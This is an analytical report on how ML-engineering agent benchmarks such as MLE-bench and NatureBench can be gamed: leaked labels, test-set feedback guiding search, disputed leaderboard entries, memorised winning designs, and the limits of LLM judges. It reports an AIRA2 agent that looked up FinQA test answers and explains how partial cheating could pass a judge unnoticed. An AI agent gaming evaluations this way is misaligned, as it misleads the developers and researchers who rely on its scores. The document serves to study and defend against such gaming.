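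A simple check for leaked answers is to train a model on each column alone. Bronze in the pizza competition requires an AUC of 0.692, so a single column that gives 1.0 needs an explanation. *NatureBench* looked for faults by running Claude Opus 4.6 on every candidate task and examining the score, log and task files together. This exposed leaked answers and other defects, and *NatureBench* repaired or dropped the affected tasks.

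Faults in MLE-bench can make a competition harder as well as easier. In the competition on magnetic interactions, the file of molecular structures lacks the test molecules, so agents have less information than human competitors had. In a speech-recognition competition, the new test set does not properly separate its speakers from those in the training data, which probably makes the task easier.

The maintainers have postponed the repairs because changing the tasks would invalidate the existing leaderboard. They plan to release all the fixes in a second version, with a column showing which version each result used. In the April 2026 copy of the leaderboard, they still describe the second version as upcoming. Until it is released, they ask developers to include the faulty competitions in their overall scores. Developers could also report a rate for the other 71 competitions.

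### Search steered by test scores

An agent ordinarily compares its candidate solutions on validation data that it sets aside from the training data. With test-set feedback, the search program instead uses each candidate's score on the hidden test set to decide which candidates to keep or improve. Even if the agent never sees a label, its choices come to fit the quirks of the test set.

Suppose an agent has 100 candidates that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and the test set has 1,000 rows. The standard error of each measured accuracy is

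$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{1000}}\approx 0.0095$$

If the candidates' errors are independent, the best of the 100 will score about 2.5 standard errors above the true value, or 92.4%. An agent that picks by test score gains 2.4 points without improving anything. Real candidates tend to make similar mistakes, so the gain would usually be smaller, but it could still move a submission across a medal cut-off on a crowded leaderboard.

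Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite experiments on an earlier agent, AIRA-dojo, in which choosing the final submission by test score instead of validation score raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. That gain comes from the final choice alone, and an agent that used test scores throughout its search could gain more.

Agents can get reliable feedback without the test labels. For AIRA2, Hambardzumyan and colleagues split the labelled data once, before the search begins. The agent trains on 80%, scores on another 10% guide the search, and scores on the last 10% determine which solution to submit. A separate program does the scoring, and the agent cannot see the labels in either 10% portion.

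An agent with this arrangement rose from an average of the 71.8th percentile after 24 hours to the 76.0th after 72, while an otherwise identical agent without it went from the 56.8th to the 56.3rd. The submissions the first agent chose came within about four percentile points of the best it could have chosen by looking at the test scores.

The rules of *NatureBench* allow agents to send a submission to a scoring service during a four-hour run and get back its scores on the hidden test set. All agents have the same service, so none has an unfair advantage over the others. Comparisons with the published results are less reliable, because an agent may have adjusted its method to the test set more than the original researchers did.

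### The dispute over the MLE-bench leaderboard

Test-set feedback became a public issue for MLE-bench in February 2026, when hundredwz submitted results for the agent LoongFlow in *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)* (2026). A commenter objected that LoongFlow graded each candidate against the private test labels and used the score to guide its search. The commenter considered this equivalent to training on the test set and wanted a separate leaderboard for such entries. Another commenter replied that nobody can tell whether teams that don't publish their code do the same.

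A maintainer replied that the benchmark does not require source code or a full description of the method, although the leaderboard shows whether code is available. The maintainer accepted the entry on 20 February. The maintainers later moved it to a separate list with Disarray, whose developers had also disclosed test-set feedback. For these two entries, the leaderboard's mark for known leakage therefore covers feedback from the grader as well as labels left in the task files.

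A GitHub user then went through the published code and papers and alleged that at least two agents on the main leaderboard had used test-set feedback too. One was the FM Agent, which had three entries. According to this user, its public code included a program for the competition on insulting comments that graded each candidate on the private test set and calculated

$$\text{fitness}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}+m$$

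Here $s$ is the test score, with its sign reversed if lower is better, and $m$ is 0 without a medal, 1 for bronze, 2 for silver and 3 for gold. The first term always lies between 0 and 1, so a candidate that won bronze would outrank every candidate without a medal.

The FM Agent team had said its agent used "feedback solely from an independently partitioned validation set". The user replied that the code's public history contained no MLE-bench evaluator that used such a set, and that the team had emptied the repository on 15 March 2026. Code for one example competition does not prove that the team used the same code for its leaderboard runs, but outsiders cannot confirm the team's statement without the code for those runs. If the allegation is correct, the FM Agent's medal rates are not comparable with those of agents that had only validation scores.

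The user's other example was KAPSO, listed on the leaderboard as Leeroo, with a medal rate of 50.7%. The user reported that it graded every valid submission on the test set and stopped as soon as one won a medal, and that its developers had described this rule in their paper. Even if KAPSO used the grades only to decide when to stop, the effect could be large. If each of ten submissions has an independent 10% chance of a medal, the chance that at least one succeeds is

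$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%$$

An agent that had to choose one of the ten without the test labels might do little better than 10%.

By the user's count, only 15 of 28 entries on the main leaderboard came with a complete implementation, and five had neither code nor a paper. The user argued that moving only the entries whose developers had disclosed test-set feedback gave teams a reason to disclose less, and proposed a single leaderboard with columns for test-set feedback, hardware and outside knowledge instead.

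In a later submission, *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, BenMyoung (2026) reported results for Cobra Agent and stated that no test scores had guided its behaviour. A commenter noticed that the agent checked the validity of its files with the full scoring command instead of the official validation server. The scoring command also prints the score and the medal thresholds. BenMyoung replied that the tool discarded this output and showed the agent only whether the file was valid.

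The published part of the code fits that account, but the team has not published the function that runs the command. BenMyoung also wrote that the developers had logged the output and used it for debugging early on. If they saw test scores while designing the agent, those scores could have influenced the design even though the agent never received them.

The maintainers paused new submissions in April 2026, according to *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026). That submission, filed in May, includes a declaration that the scaffold gave the agent no signals from the held-out test set.

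Even with such a declaration, the headline figure needs checking. warlockee reports 20 medals in 22 competitions, but its list replaces MLE-bench Lite's New York taxi competition with Spaceship Titanic, which is not in the benchmark. The agent won gold in Spaceship Titanic and no medal in the taxi competition, which the submission attributes to a grading error. On the official list, it would have medals in 19 of the 22 competitions, or 86.4%.

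### Predictions written by hand

A language model could do well in some competitions without training anything. In a competition to detect insulting comments, for example, it could read the test comments and label them itself. This would show that it understands insults, but the benchmark is meant to measure whether it can build a model that detects them. It might also have memorized the test labels from its training data. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4's base model, the version before chat training, could reproduce several rows of Kaggle's Titanic dataset after reading the first few.

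MLE-bench bans hand-written predictions for both reasons. To enforce the ban, Chan and colleagues had GPT-4o inspect the agents' logs. GPT-4o also checked for calls to another language model through an outside service and for attempts to reach unauthorised resources. The researchers read the flagged cases themselves and found no rule-breaking in the 2024 experiments.

An inspector can miss a violation in a long log, so it would help to also rerun the program with the test rows shuffled and their identifiers replaced. A working model should give each case nearly the same prediction as before, while a program that looks up stored answers by row or identifier would fail. A program that looks up answers by the text of each comment would still pass, so someone would also need to read the code.

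### Copied and remembered solutions

Agents are not allowed to look up solutions online, but their language models may have been trained on many of them. Chan and colleagues compare agents' code with public notebooks using Dolos, a program that detects plagiarism in source code. They disqualify and review any attempt that is more than 60% similar to one of the competition's top 50 notebooks. They found no plagiarism among the medal-winning submissions of 2024.

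A similarity limit can catch copied code, but an agent can also reuse the winning idea in its own code. Cobra Agent may have done this in AI4Code, a competition where models restore the order of the cells in a programming notebook. It scored between 0.855 and 0.861, just above the bronze cut-off of 0.853. A commenter on the submission said no other agent had scored above 0.836.

The commenter examined the team's published code and listed six design choices that also appear in the winning Kaggle solution from 2022. For instance, both systems read the whole notebook as one sequence and predict each cell's relative position. The team's code used a different pretrained model from the winner's, and the second-placed team in the Kaggle competition took a very different approach.

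The commenter suggested that a language model could have reproduced the design from its training data, without accusing the team of cheating. The commenter also asked whether anyone had run the plagiarism check. BenMyoung did not address this in their next reply, but said the team would update the submission once the maintainers published new criteria.

Even if the agent remembered the design, it still had to write working code and train a model well to win its medal. *NatureBench* tested Claude Opus 4.6 by giving it the source papers and telling it to reproduce their methods. The model came within 5% of the published result, or beat it, on only 30 of 90 tasks. Remembering the winning design is therefore far from a guarantee of a high score. But a medal won with a remembered design is poor evidence that the agent could find a good design for a new problem.

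Chan and colleagues tested in two ways whether memory was raising GPT-4o's scores. First, they measured how familiar its base model was with each competition's web page and five most popular discussion posts, where winners often explain their methods. For a text of $T$ tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes, familiarity is

$$F=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

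Familiarity is the average probability that the model gives to each token in a text after reading the ones before it. A text that the model saw often in training should get a high value. The researchers found no correlation between familiarity and GPT-4o's performance.

MLE-bench's second test used rewritten versions of all 75 task descriptions, which disguised the competitions they came from. GPT-4o in AIDE won medals in 8.5 ± 0.6% of runs with the original descriptions and 8.4 ± 1.0% with the disguised ones. If GPT-4o had depended on recognising competitions from their descriptions, its medal rate should have been lower with the disguised ones.

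The combined standard error of the two rates is about 1.2 points, so the test could have missed a real drop of two points, which would be almost a quarter of GPT-4o's medals. The researchers disguised only the descriptions, so a model might still recognise a competition from details in its data, such as the column names.

These results also apply only to GPT-4o. Chan and colleagues make no guarantees about later models, which may have been trained on more text about the competitions and may be better at using what they have memorized. Agents built on newer models now win medals in over 60% of competitions, so memorization could account for many more medals than it could in 2024. Developers could repeat the test with disguised descriptions on each new model, and preferably also test it on competitions that ended after its training data were collected.

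### Judges that review the solution

*NatureBench* uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its judge to review each run after it ends. The judge looks for invented outputs, fixed rules where the agent should have trained a model, recovered answers, abuse of the scoring feedback and attempts to avoid training.

The judge rejected 34 of 1,062 scored submissions (3.2%), a count calculated from the published rates. GPT-5.5 accounted for 13 of those rejections. It matched or beat the published result on 40 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 43. If the judge wrongly rejected even four GPT-5.5 submissions that reached the published result, GPT-5.5 should have ranked first on this measure.

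Even an accurate judge can be wrong in a large share of the runs it flags, because most runs are honest. Suppose 3% of runs use a forbidden shortcut, and the judge catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of the honest runs. The share of flagged runs that are honest is then

$$\frac{0.97\times 0.02}{0.97\times 0.02+0.03\times 0.90}\approx 42\%$$

The ban on fixed rules is a likely source of false alarms. If a physical formula solves a scientific task better than a trained model, a researcher would be right to use it, but the judge might reject it as a shortcut.

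The judge might also favour agents built on models from its own family, though the figures do not establish a bias. It rejected nothing from the two Claude Opus agents, but it also rejected nothing from the agents that used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M3.

Some shortcuts are easy to miss. In the pizza competition, a judge might see a standard model trained on all the columns and find nothing unusual unless it knew what the giver's username implies.

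A very high score can prompt a closer look, but an agent that cheats only partly may not attract attention. In AIRA2's perfect FinQA run, the agent had looked up the test answers, while the other three runs averaged about 0.56. If an agent looked up half of the answers and got 56% of the rest right, it would score

$$0.5+0.5\times 0.56=0.78$$

This almost equals the published result of 0.7803, so the score would look like a good but believable result.

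Judges are also unreliable at rating ideas. *MLRC-Bench*, which tests agents on seven machine-learning research competitions, found that a language model's ratings of how innovative the solutions were did not match how well they performed. The best agent tested closed only 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human score.

Before relying on a judge, developers could test it on runs with planted shortcuts and on runs that people have checked and found honest. They could then publish how often it misses the shortcuts and how often it rejects honest runs. When rankings are close, they could also have people review every rejected run and a random sample of the accepted ones.
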